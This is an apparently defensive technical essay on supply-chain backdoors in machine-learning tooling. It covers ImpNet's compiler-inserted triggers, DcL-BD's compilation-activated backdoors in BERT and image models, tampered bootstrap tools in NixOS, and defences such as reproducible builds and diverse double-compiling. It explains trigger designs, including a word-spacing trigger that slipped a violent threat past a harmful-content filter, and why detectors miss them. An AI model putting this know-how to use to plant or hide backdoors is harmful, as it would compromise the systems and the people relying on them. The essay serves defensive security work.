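Checks on the training run cannot detect a backdoor that someone adds afterwards. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used open-source deep-learning compiler, to insert a small trigger detector into each model it compiles. If the detector finds the trigger, the compiled model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

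The image trigger is a 10-by-10-pixel patch in a low-contrast area. In each of the three colour channels, every pixel either equals the patch's reference value or differs from it by one step, following a secret pattern that people cannot see. The text trigger depends on the gaps between repeated words. In one example, a violent threat passed a harmful-content filter because the word "and" appeared at the right intervals. The attacker can also use blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces.

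ImpNet's backdoor worked every time and did not reduce accuracy, because the compiler adds it as an exact rule that the model doesn't have to learn. Thompson's compiler added a second password in the same way. Several of the same researchers had worked on the data-ordering attack, and *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, presents ImpNet as a combination of that work and Thompson's idea.

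Tests of the data, weights and architecture miss ImpNet because the backdoor does not exist until compilation. A signature check would also miss it, and retraining doesn't help if the company uses the same compiler again. Some compiler tests make harmless changes to a model and check that its answers stay the same. These tests also miss the backdoor, because none of their inputs contain the trigger.

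Inspecting the compiled code is possible but hard. Clifford and colleagues examined an infected copy of BERT, a language model from 2018, with a tool that turns binaries back into more readable code. The overall structure looked the same as in a clean copy, but one function of about 12,000 lines had about 600 extra. The names of the added functions hinted at their purpose, but an attacker could remove that hint. People often miss such additions even in the model's graph, which is easier to read. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study in which only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed an added section.

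One defense is to run every live input twice, once with slight random noise, and compare the answers. The noise would destroy the exact pixel values that ImpNet's image trigger needs. This defense doubles the computation needed to run the model and can catch the attack only when somebody uses the trigger. An attacker could also design a trigger that survives noise. A better test is to compile the same model with a clean, independently built copy of the same compiler and compare the two compiled files.

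ImpNet is grade 2, like the counterfeit Xcode, except that the clean input is a model instead of source code. The prototype's malicious code was in a readable Python function inside TVM, so someone who audited the compiler could have found it. An attacker could avoid that by distributing only a binary. To reach grade 3, the attack would also have to insert itself into new versions of TVM.

In the ImpNet experiments, the attack made image models and BERT give a wrong label. A chatbot generates its answer one token at a time, each based on the text so far, so a hidden rule would have to control the whole sequence or change an early token and let the model continue from there. Neither seems impossible, but the experiments don't show how reliably either would work.

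### Why random testing cannot find a 300-bit trigger

ImpNet's image patch contains 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 colour values, and each either matches the reference value or doesn't. That gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Suppose a tester knows the whole design except the secret pattern. A billion computers, each testing a billion images a second since the universe began about 14 billion years ago, would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ images by now. A standard image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 positions for the patch. Even if each position counts as a separate guess, which favors the tester, the total is about 2 × 10⁴⁰ guesses, and the chance that any of them was right is about 1 in 10⁵⁰. Ordinary test images would be much less likely to contain the pattern, because they aren't designed to include such patterns.

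Detectors such as Neural Cleanse, which start with a guess at the trigger and gradually improve it, don't help much either. This method can work when a learned backdoor responds a little to a half-correct trigger, but ImpNet's rule gives no response until all 300 values are right, so the tester can't tell whether a guess is getting closer.

The text trigger is much weaker. It uses seven gaps of one to nine tokens (words or parts of words), which gives 9⁷ = 4,782,969 possible patterns, or about 22 bits. The researchers searched all of Wikipedia and found no match, so ordinary test data would almost certainly not contain the trigger. But a tester who knew the design could try every pattern in about 80 minutes at 1,000 texts a second. The attacker could prevent this by using more gaps. With 20 gaps, the same search would take almost 400 million years, though the trigger would need a longer text.

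### DcL-BD: a model file that exploits clean compilers

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can get a backdoor into a compiled model without tampering with any tool. Their attack, DcL-BD, uses a model file that behaves normally as downloaded, even when the trigger is present. The backdoor appears when the victim compiles the model with an official, unmodified compiler.

The attack uses a tiny rounding difference as an on-off switch. Many networks contain activation functions that output zero when a value is below a threshold and pass the value on when it is above. When an image contains the trigger, the original and compiled models calculate slightly different inputs to such a function. The researchers set the threshold between the two values, so that only the compiled model passes its value on. They then trained the later layers to output the attacker's label when they receive that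 value.

The researchers tested six image models with the same three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as would be expected by chance. After compilation, it succeeded between 96.6 and 100 percent of the time, whereas the paper's abstract reports 100 percent. On ordinary images, the original and compiled models gave the same label at least 99.9 percent of the time. The attack also worked on one of the image models with two other compilers, TensorRT and MLIR, and reached a 99 percent success rate on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models.

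A company that compared the compiled and uncompiled models on ordinary images would find almost no difference. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores close to those of clean ones. Even if the company somehow had the trigger, it could miss the backdoor by testing on the wrong machine. One version of the attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but only at chance level with the same compiler on a CPU.

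DcL-BD doesn't fit the three grades well because they describe tampering with tools. It is closest to grade 1, since the malicious component is the published file, but inspecting that file does not reveal the backdoor. Rebuilding the compiler from source would not help, because the attack relies on a clean compiler.

The simplest protection is to run the model without compiling it. Fine-tuning also helps. In three models, it cut the attack's success rate from about 100 percent to 24, 18 and 5 percent, compared with 10, 10 and 1 percent for clean models. The fine-tuning planned by the company in the example would therefore weaken the backdoor, but the company couldn't count on it to remove the backdoor. Running detectors on the compiled version is also worthwhile, because the backdoor is active there.

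Chen and colleagues also searched models nobody had attacked for inputs that get a different answer after compilation. They compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face with PyTorch's compiler on one GPU. For each model, they adjusted images until its top two answers were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could change which one came first. They then removed as much of the image as they could while the rest still changed the answer at least 80 percent of the time. They found such "natural triggers" in 31 models.

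This is weaker evidence of danger than the deliberate attack. The remaining patterns were large, so an attacker would have to control much of the image, and the method searches for any change of answer rather than one the attacker has chosen. But it does show that rounding can change the decisions of popular models on some inputs, contrary to the usual assurance that it never does.

Results from BERT and RoBERTa don't establish whether large language models are more or less exposed to DcL-BD. Large language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which have larger rounding differences, and the researchers found the attack more successful at 32 and 16 bits than at 64. But the software that serves these models often changes the order of calculations with the number of users, so an attacker might not be able to predict the rounding.

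### Choosing tests for the fine-tuning job

The table shows how six tests would perform against the five attacks. Several entries are inferences from how the attacks work, because nobody has tried every test on every attack.

| Test | Data ordering | Loss code | AiSPY | ImpNet | DcL-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the examples that reach the model with the expected order | Yes | No: the code makes its own examples | No, if the extension repeats the image after the check | No | No |
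| Rerun random training steps with separate loss code and another runtime | Only if the rerun also draws its own batches | Yes, once the code is active | Probably | No: training was clean | No: the file was malicious before fine-tuning |
| Run backdoor detectors on the uncompiled model | Unknown | Only if the attacker has not trained against them | Perhaps for a visible patch | No | No |
| Compare original and compiled models on ordinary inputs | No: both have the backdoor | No: both have the backdoor | No: both have the backdoor | No | No |
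| Compile with a clean second copy of the compiler and compare the files | No | No | No | Yes | No: both files have the backdoor |
| Add slight noise to live inputs and compare the answers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes for the image trigger, when someone uses it | Unknown |

Engineers probably run the fourth test more often than the others, but it catches none of the five. It is still worth running because it finds ordinary compiler bugs, but a good result is very weak evidence that there is no backdoor.

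The company can avoid some of this testing by using fewer tools. It can train without third-party runtime extensions and skip the separate compilation step before deployment if the model is fast enough without it. It should never accept a model that somebody else has compiled. Reading the loss function takes an afternoon and deals with the easiest attack. These measures, together with a check on the order of the examples, are reasonable against an OC3 attacker.

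To defend against OC4, the company should also rerun training steps and compare compiled files. Both tests need a second copy of the tools, one that the attacker has not reached. Downloading the same binary again would also download any backdoor in it, so someone has to build the second copy from source code.

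## Rebuilding the tools from source

An engineer who wants that second copy of PyTorch can download its source code, compile it on a machine the attacker has never reached, and compare the result with the copy on the training server. If the two files have the same hash, whoever built the server's copy used the same source code and added nothing to it, except anything the engineer's own tools also added.

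This comparison works only if the build produces the same bytes every time. Otherwise the hashes will differ even without tampering. The engineer's tools must also be clean, because a tampered compiler on both machines would put the same backdoor into both copies. Reproducible builds meet the first requirement, and a bootstrap seed small enough to inspect largely meets the second.

### What a reproducible build can expose

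A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source code in the same specified environment gets bit-for-bit identical output. Reproducible Builds (2026), the monthly report of a project that promotes the practice, describes the purpose of reproducible builds as letting several parties agree on whether a build was compromised. If SolarWinds' Orion had been reproducible, an auditor with the source code could have rebuilt it elsewhere and got a different hash than the released version's.

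Builds often vary for mundane reasons. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk to fellow developers of the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) attributes the variation mostly to timestamps and build paths. A compiler or packaging tool may write the current time or the name of its working folder into its output. Developers can usually fix this by omitting the detail or setting it to a constant.

Levsen also points out that insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly. For example, an attacker put part of the xz utils backdoor into the official source archive, so every honest rebuild from that archive would have contained the backdoor and matched the others.

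### How much software people can reproduce

Debian records the exact version of every package installed when it builds a program. Since 2024, a public service has used these records to repeat the builds and compare the results with the files Debian distributes. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2 percent of packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs matched in forky, the next Debian release, and 95.6 percent in trixie, the current one. The rate for trixie's security updates was lower, at 82.7 percent, but this was a small group in which only 15 packages failed.

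An older service builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds listed 95.4 percent of forky's packages as passing this stricter test. The test is better at finding causes of variation, but it doesn't check the files that users download.

In *bits from the release team* (2026), Debian's release managers announced that they had begun blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, according to a follow-up message from Debian (2026), and existing packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

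Even when 97 percent of packages are reproducible, an attacker needs to compromise only one of the rest. On the computer in Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible. All 60 probably differ only in things like dates, but someone has to examine the differences to find out.

Builds have also become more reproducible in Nix, a package manager that specifies each build environment precisely. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from snapshots of Nix's collection dated between 2017 and 2023. Over 99 percent still built. The share identical to the original builds ranged from 69 to 91 percent and rose over time.

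Python packages are much further behind. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) took 12,180 popular releases from PyPI and removed the 1,731 that contained compiled code, including PyTorch, because neither of their rebuilding tools, macaron and oss-rebuild, handles such packages. Macaron rebuilt 68 percent of the rest, and 15.4 percent of those rebuilds were identical to the published files. Oss-rebuild rebuilt 56.5 percent, of which 19.1 percent were identical. Each tool reproduced only about a tenth of the releases it tried.

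Many rebuilds failed because the tools couldn't identify which source code to use. Build records help, but one for the package freezegun named the commit that started the release process rather than a later one that changed the version number, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2. The problems with LiteLLM were different: oss-rebuild did not support the build tool for one of its 2026 releases, and macaron couldn't get a component that another release needed.

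Most differences between published and rebuilt packages came from descriptive files, such as one naming the program that made the package. Dietrich and White wrote a comparison tool, daleq4py, that ignores such details, as well as comments and formatting in the code. Among rebuilds that started from matching source code, it accepted 60.2 percent of macaron's and 78.9 percent of oss-rebuild's. Ignoring these differences is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, and the tool would still detect an extra folder like the one in LiteLLM 1.107.0. But an attacker can study what the tool ignores, so an identical hash remains stronger evidence.

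A company that plans to check its packages this way should do it soon after each release. Reproducible Builds summarizes a study of 18,904 Android app versions that had once been reproducible. When researchers tried to rebuild them, 17 percent no longer built, mostly because a dependency had disappeared.

### Guix's 357-byte seed

Debian's check could miss a backdoor even if every package matched, because the service recreates the original environment by installing the same compiler binary that Debian used. If an attacker had tampered with that binary, every rebuilder would install it, produce the same backdoor and report a match. Checking for this requires tracing Debian's compiler back through each earlier compiler used to build it, to the ready-made binaries of the bootstrap seed.

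GNU Guix, a distribution whose developers try to build everything from source, once relied on a seed of about 250 megabytes of prebuilt binaries, which its developers described as practically impossible to audit. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced in 2023 that the chain of builds now begins with hex0, a 357-byte program. Hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte that each pair stands for. Its own source code consists of 714 such digits, with comments explaining each instruction, so somebody who knows the processor's instructions can check it by hand.

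From there, Guix builds increasingly capable tools:

1. Hex0 builds a series of small assemblers and similar tools, ending with M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
2. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme, written in about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes comes with a C compiler written in Scheme.
3. The Mes compiler builds TinyCC, a small but more complete C compiler.
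4. TinyCC is used to build old versions of the standard GNU tools, including GCC 2.95.3, a compiler from 2001.
5. That compiler leads through further versions to GCC 4.9.4, and from there to the current compiler and more than 22,000 packages.

The rebuild has to go through old software because newer tools depend on one another. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and building the GNU C library has required Python since 2018.

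This chain leaves no compiler binary of unknown origin where Thompson's attack could start. An attacker would have to hide the tampering in source code that people can read, which makes it grade 1. Someone still has to read that code to find the tampering, and few people have much reason to study a compiler from 2001.

In 2023, Guix also ran its first builds with a prebuilt copy of Guile, another Scheme interpreter. This binary was about 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times the size of hex0. The developers said they wanted to remove it. Until they do, Guile is a better target for an attacker than hex0, because it starts the early build steps and could alter their output. The bootstrap also needs a computer with a working operating system and firmware, which the chain doesn't cover.

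### One tampered tool in the NixOS seed

NixOS, the distribution built with Nix, starts from a seed of about twenty prebuilt programs, including a C compiler. It uses them to rebuild the same tools from source in several stages, and the final set doesn't refer to the seed. Malka and colleagues showed in 2026 that tampering in the seed can survive this process.

Researchers tampered with strip, a utility that makes finished programs smaller by removing information only developers need. NixOS runs strip on almost every program after compiling it. The tampered copy added a small piece of code to each program it processed and then did its normal job. When NixOS built a new strip from clean source code, the old strip added the code to the new one, which then did the same at the next stage.

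Malka and colleagues give three conditions that a tool must meet to carry such an attack:

- The bootstrap uses a ready-made copy of the tool before building the tool from source.
- An earlier copy of the tool modifies the newly built copy.
- The modified copy later does the same to other programs, including its own replacement.

The researchers checked nearly forty utilities in the NixOS bootstrap. Like strip, patchelf, which changes where a program looks for its libraries, met all three conditions. They also considered install and cp plausible carriers because these copy new programs into place, although whether they handle a given package's programs depends on its installation commands. Tools such as make, sed and tar don't normally rewrite finished programs.

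To measure how far the attack spread, the researchers built the NixOS graphical installer, which contains 1,199 packages. Their added code printed "You've been pwned!" whenever an affected program started, except during builds, when it stayed silent to avoid breaking tests. Every package built successfully. Of the 3,791 programs users could start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. All of NixOS's functional tests passed, covering tasks such as using the desktop and installing the system on a virtual machine.

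The one exception was Firefox. Its build instructions happen to turn strip off, so the tampered copy never touched it.

Rebuilding would not have exposed the attack. The tampered strip adds the same bytes every time, so anyone who starts from the same seed gets the same infected programs with the same hashes. NixOS could be 100 percent reproducible and still distribute the backdoor to everyone. Repeating the build with a different compiler, as in the usual form of diverse double-compiling, would not help either if the same strip processed both results. Guix's seed contains no copy of strip, so this attack could not start there, though an attacker might be able to use the Guile binary instead.

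Malka and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype works only on certain kinds of program file for one type of processor, and that it might not transfer directly to other distributions, which may not run strip by default. They also made it easy to find, with its printed message and a clearly labelled block of code. A real attacker could leave out the message and the label, and have the code only copy itself into new versions of strip until it reached its target, possibly years later. The experiment covered a single bootstrap of one version of NixOS, so it is weaker evidence that the tampering would survive years of changes.

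The prototype also doesn't infect shared libraries, where most of PyTorch's compiled code is. This limitation would not protect a training run, because the prototype did infect the Python interpreter, and code added there runs before the first line of every training script.

### Building PyTorch, JAX and Triton from source

Most of the work in building PyTorch lies outside its Python code. The Guix developer Ludovic Courtès was surprised to find that PyTorch, which looks like a Python package, is "first and foremost a large C++ code base" and includes copies of many other projects' source code (Courtès 2021, LWN). Guix developers have since packaged those projects separately. *Update PyTorch to 2.5.1* (Elsing 2025), a set of changes to Guix, includes a step that regenerates files in Intel's oneDNN library that its developers had created with a program. This precaution is worthwhile because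 hardly anyone reads generated code and an attacker could easily hide something in it.

On x86 processors, Guix's CPU version of PyTorch can be traced back almost entirely to readable source code. Debian also builds a CPU version from source, but starts from its own earlier binaries.

The chain reaches nearly as far for AMD's GPUs, because AMD publishes most of the source code for ROCm, its equivalent of CUDA. A Guix developer reported on a GNU mailing list (2024) that they had built PyTorch with ROCm 6.0.2, but had tested it on only one type of GPU and accepted lower standards than usual for the ROCm packages. Guix has since taken over ROCm packages from a separate collection, and slides from the 2026 FOSDEM conference show a new option for choosing which AMD GPUs to build for. Debian was further behind in March 2025. Debian's *Working towards pytorch-rocm* (2025) describes a developer who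 had built only parts of PyTorch and was waiting for newer ROCm packages. Debian's *Finishing the ROCm 6 update* (2025) records a more successful attempt that still needed work.

The company in the example has NVIDIA GPUs, so its chain is much shorter. *GSoC 2025 Report* (Thakkar, 2025) explains that nothing in Debian's main collection may depend on a closed GPU package, and Guix also excludes closed software. Nix allows it only if the user turns on the `allowUnfree` setting, as in the forum thread *jaxlibWithCuda not using CUDA*. With that setting on, Nix compiles PyTorch's public source code with NVIDIA's prebuilt compiler, nvcc, and links it to closed libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN.

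The open compiler Clang can replace part of nvcc by translating CUDA code into PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA documents publicly. But the GPU can't run PTX, so the code still has to pass through NVIDIA's closed assembler, ptxas, or similar closed code in the driver.

JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, also needs ptxas when it runs on NVIDIA GPUs. It can be harder to build than PyTorch. Nix marks its recipe for building the compiled part of JAX 0.4.28 from source as "broken" because the recipe needs updating for a newer version of Bazel, Google's build tool. Users can install a ready-made binary instead, but that defeats the purpose of rebuilding.

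Triton's public source code can be misleading in the same way. By default, its build script downloads a prebuilt copy of LLVM, a large set of compiler components that Triton relies on. An engineer who follows the standard instructions therefore compiles only part of the compiler from source. To compile all of it, they also have to build LLVM, which Triton's developers support.

| Framework and hardware | What someone can build from source | What they still have to trust |
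|---|---|---|
| PyTorch on a CPU | All of it | The processor and its firmware |
| PyTorch on an AMD GPU | PyTorch and most of ROCm | AMD's remaining closed parts and GPU firmware |
| PyTorch on an NVIDIA GPU | PyTorch itself | nvcc, ptxas, cuBLAS, cuDNN, the closed driver parts and GPU firmware |
| JAX on an NVIDIA GPU | JAX, if the build recipe works | ptxas, the CUDA libraries, the closed driver parts and GPU firmware |
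| Triton on an NVIDIA GPU | Triton and LLVM | ptxas, the closed driver parts and GPU firmware |

Nobody seems to have published a reproducibility rate for the GPU versions of these frameworks. Debian's service for comparing rebuilt packages with the distributed ones covers its main collection, so an engineer can look up the CPU version of PyTorch there. Matching PyTorch's official GPU binaries would be hard because the output depends on the exact compiler, the list of GPUs and many other settings. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells users of its AMD supercomputers that they need a matching ROCm version and a supported compiler. It also recommends taking stable releases from AMD's copy of the PyTorch repository instead of the main one, so the source code can differ between builds too.

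The company can use its own build without matching it to the official binary. It would then depend on its own build machines instead of PyTorch's, which Stawinski and Khan broke into. Two engineers could build the same version separately, with identical settings, and compare their results.

Neither engineer can check nvcc or ptxas in this way, since both would be using NVIDIA's binaries. Thompson's backdoor had to reproduce itself to survive rebuilding, but one in ptxas wouldn't need to, because nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild ptxas. An attacker with lasting access to NVIDIA's build system could add the backdoor to each new release. For NVIDIA's customers, a grade 2 attack on a closed tool is as hard to remove as a grade 3 attack on an open one.

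The CPU version of PyTorch is a partial workaround. The company could use it to rerun a random sample of training steps, the test that might expose AiSPY. A CPU build from Guix contains no NVIDIA code, so tampering with NVIDIA's compiler or libraries could not affect its results. The main problem is speed. If the CPUs are a hundred times slower than the GPUs, checking 1 percent of the steps takes as long as the whole training run. That may be acceptable for fine-tuning, but hardly for training a frontier model.

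### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proof can remove the need to trust a compiler, even if the compiler isn't rebuilt. The proof must be written in a formal language so that a program called a proof checker can verify every step.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the code it produces does only what the C source code allows. In 2011, researchers tested it and several other C compilers with randomly generated programs. Each of the other compilers silently produced wrong code for some programs, but the researchers found no such errors in the latest version of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

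The proof covers CompCert as written in the language of the proof checker Rocq. To get a program they can run, CompCert's developers translate this into OCaml and compile it with the ordinary OCaml compiler. If an attacker had tampered with that compiler, it could add a backdoor to CompCert while the proof remained valid. CakeML, a compiler for a language related to OCaml, avoids this risk because its developers used it to compile itself inside the proof checker HOL4. That step involved no ordinary compiler that could add a backdoor, and it gave them a proof about the finished machine code.

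Neither compiler can build PyTorch, which is mostly C++, CUDA and Python. Proofs have also taken a lot of work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that even experts find them slow to write and easy to get wrong.

AI has now made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with researchers at the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of unusual inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). The researchers automatically turned these tests into formal statements (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Claude then proved that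 the test programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. It also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

These proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source faithfully. If a tampered compiler had introduced a memory error that an input could trigger, the proof would have failed. But most backdoors don't require a memory error. Thompson's login program accepted an extra password without crashing, so a proof that it never crashes would have been correct despite the backdoor.

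A proof can rule out such a backdoor only if it states what the program should do. For a login program, the statement would be that it accepts the user's real password and nothing else. Claude produced one proof of this kind, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows the published standard. A person has to check that the statement is complete, and this is now the harder part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Such a statement is much harder to write for a training framework, and harder still for the behaviour of the model it produces.

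The 123 proofs also apply only to binaries for RISC-V, a processor design that few training servers use. The same library compiled for an Intel or AMD processor is a different binary and would need its own proof.

OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read them all, because the proof checker examines every step, so it doesn't matter whether the author was careless or hostile. The result therefore depends on the checker, Rocq. Its core is far smaller than a compiler such as GCC, but its developers keep a public list of serious bugs, which has grown by roughly one a year. Rocq is also an OCaml program that somebody had to compile, and a tampered copy could accept a false proof.

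Researchers have applied the same method to proof checkers. They proved that the machine code of Candle, a checker built with CakeML, accepts only valid proofs. HOL4 checked that proof, but no comparable proof covers the copy of HOL4 that the researchers ran.

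## Comparing results from independently built tools

Even a machine-checked proof depends on a proof checker that somebody compiled, so a tester needs a way to check a compiler's binary. Diverse double-compiling checks the binary without anyone having to read it. The programmer Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short 1998 message. David A. Wheeler named it and gave the first public demonstration in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), which began as a 2005 conference paper. His doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), added a formal proof and a test on a large compiler.

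### The two compilations

Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, and s the source code from which its developers say they built it. The tester also needs T, a compiler with a different origin that can compile s. If c(s, X) stands for the binary that compiler X produces from source code s, the test has three steps:

1. Compile s with T. The result, c(s, T), is stage 1.
2. Use stage 1 to compile s again. The result, c(s, c(s, T)), is stage 2.
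3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 and A are normally different files, because T and A translate s into different instructions. But stage 1 and A are both compiled from s, so they should behave alike and produce the same file when they compile s. That file should be A, because A's developers produced A by compiling s with a copy of the same compiler.

The test allows the two compilers to produce different output, though people often think it requires identical output. A misprint in the 2005 paper may have contributed to this misunderstanding by listing stage 1 among the files that should match. Wheeler has since corrected the list, replacing stage 1 with c(s, A), the result of compiling s with A itself.

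Compiling s with A is a useful preliminary check. If the result isn't A, the tester has probably used the wrong settings or is missing some information about the original build. An infected compiler also passes this check because it puts its backdoor into the new copy.

The 2005 version covers only compilers that compiled themselves. The dissertation covers the general case by also using the source code of A's parent, the compiler that produced A. The tester compiles the parent's source code with T, then uses the result to compile A's source code.

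### One clean compiler and two infected ones

The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters. In the last column, T contains the same backdoor as A.

| | A is clean | A is infected | A and T are both infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code s | 90aa | 90aa | 90aa |
| Suspect binary A | 7c1e | d904 | d904 |
| A compiles s | 7c1e | d904 | d904 |
| T compiles s (stage 1) | 52ab | 52ab | e33f |
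| Stage 1 compiles s (stage 2) | 7c1e | 7c1e | d904 |
| Does stage 2 match A? | Yes | No | Yes |

The infected compiler in the middle column reproduces itself perfectly, and its source code is clean. The test still exposes it because A never runs while the tester produces stage 2, so A cannot add anything to the result.

In the last column, T adds the backdoor to stage 1, which then adds it to stage 2, so the match is false reassurance. If T had a different backdoor that also affected this compilation, the tester would see a mismatch in stage 2's hash.

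### What the proof establishes

Wheeler wrote the argument in first-order logic. One program found the proofs and another checked them. The main proof assumes that T translates the parent's source code accurately, and that the parent's source code describes a compiler that translates A's source code accurately. Stage 1 therefore compiles A's source code accurately, so stage 2 does exactly what that source code specifies. If A is identical to stage 2, then A also does exactly what its source code specifies.

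A second proof shows that an honest compiler always passes the test if some further conditions hold. The most demanding is that the parent's source code must be portable and deterministic, meaning that correct builds of it on different systems always produce the same output when they compile A's source code. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The cause could be a backdoor, an ordinary bug or a missing compiler setting.

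The tester also has to run the steps on machines that don't interfere with them, obtain a genuine copy of A, and use a comparison program that reports the result correctly.

A match shows that A does what its source code specifies, but that source code could itself be malicious, so someone still has to read it, along with the parent's source code if that is different. Wheeler also warns of a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker puts a self-reproducing backdoor into the source code of one release and removes it from the source code of the next. Reviewers who skip the middle release would miss it, so it is safest to repeat the test for every release.

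### Why the second compiler can be flawed

T only has to translate one program correctly. It can be slow, have bugs that don't affect this program, or even contain backdoors aimed at other software, as long as it doesn't change this compilation in the same way as the backdoor in A.

An attacker who wants to pass the test must therefore infect every compiler that the tester might choose as T. The tester chooses later, and could even write a small compiler and keep it secret. Wheeler also suggests using a compiler from before A existed, running the test on a different operating system and processor, and rearranging the source code before the first compilation so that it no longer matches the pattern that triggers a backdoor.

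In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programmers working separately from the same specification often made mistakes that affected the same inputs. Wheeler replies that two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same self-reproducing backdoor by accident. His argument is convincing for accidents, but a state could deliberately put the same backdoor into two compilers.

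An attacker would have fewer independent compilers to infect now than when Wheeler wrote. He tested GCC with Intel's C++ compiler, which Intel has since replaced with one based on LLVM, the same code base as Clang. Checking GCC with both Clang and Intel's current compiler would therefore provide much less independent evidence than checking it with two unrelated compilers.

### Tests on tcc, Lisp and GCC

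The 2005 test used GCC as T to check tcc, a small C compiler. The first attempt produced a mismatch even though nobody had tampered with anything. Wheeler traced it to two faults in tcc. A bug in converting numbers made tcc choose longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself. It also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so those bytes held whatever was already in memory. After he worked around both faults, the files matched exactly.

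The dissertation's second test is the only one of the three with a malicious compiler. The computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written two versions of a small Lisp compiler, one of which reproduced itself and altered a login program. Only the clean version matched stage 2. A listing of the differences showed the text of the altered login program, so the cause was obvious. In a large C compiler, the differences would be in machine instructions and much harder to interpret.

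For the largest test, Wheeler first tried to check the GCC binary in Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough information to rebuild it exactly. He built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 instead and tested that with Intel's compiler. The results differed at first because GCC's build script copied one library from the first stage instead of recompiling it. After he corrected the script, all seven files matched, including the main compiler of about 6.2 million bytes.

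The GCC test shows that the method works on a large compiler, but not that any GCC binary in general use was clean. It also left out the assembler, the linker and the operating system. At least one compiler that people depend on has since been tested. Malka and colleagues point to Camlboot, a project that rebuilt the OCaml compiler from simpler tools. In 2022, its developers used diverse compilation to check the ready-made binary from which OCaml is normally built, and found no trusting-trust attack. This result is also useful for proof checkers such as Rocq, which is written in OCaml.

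### A tampered tool on both sides

Leaving out the other build tools is risky. Malka and colleagues object that a tampered strip utility like the one in their NixOS attack would add the same bytes to both A and stage 2, so the files would still match.

The objection predates this attack. In a mailing-list thread titled *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) pointed out that the trust problem extends beyond the compiler until people accept something "on blind faith". Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" can include other components.

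In Wheeler's dissertation, the tester counts the assembler, linker, strip and any other doubtful program as part of A, and includes their source code in s. The tester then runs the test on a different system with its own versions of these tools. In the NixOS case, that system's clean strip would process the newly built copy of GNU strip in the first stage. The second stage would use this new copy, so the tampered one would never run and the mismatch would expose it.

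This answers the objection in principle. A shared strip breaks the assumption that the test environment doesn't interfere, so the proof doesn't cover that case. In practice, most testers would probably change only the compiler, as Wheeler himself did with GCC. A full test needs the source code of every tool and a second system that can build them all. Guix's chain of builds from hex0 would be a good starting point because its seed contains no strip. Wheeler listed testing an entire operating system this way as future work.

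Outsiders can't run even this wider test on NVIDIA's closed tools. Wheeler suggests that a supplier could show its source code to a widely trusted organization, which would run the test and publish the hashes. Because ptxas doesn't compile itself, the auditor might need only an ordinary rebuild from its source code, using a checked compiler and clean build tools.

### Why training results rarely match exactly

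A training run resembles a compilation in that it turns code, data and starting weights into a file of finished weights. An engineer might therefore hope to train the same model with two independent sets of tools and compare hashes of the results.

Comparing training results from independently built tools usually fails because two untampered builds of PyTorch can round the same sums differently, so training doesn't meet Wheeler's condition of being portable and deterministic. Unset bytes in tcc caused the same problem on a small scale, but the developer could remove that variation by fixing a line of code.

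Even one machine can give different results from one run to the next. On a GPU, thousands of threads may add their values to the same total in whatever order they finish. PyTorch has a setting that selects deterministic methods, but its developers don't guarantee identical results across versions or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU.

Fixing the order can also slow training. *DASH* (2026), a paper on deterministic training, reports that doing so can reduce the speed of FlashAttention-3's backward pass by up to 37.9 percent. FlashAttention-3 is a widely used attention program, and its backward pass calculates gradients. Better scheduling made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster.

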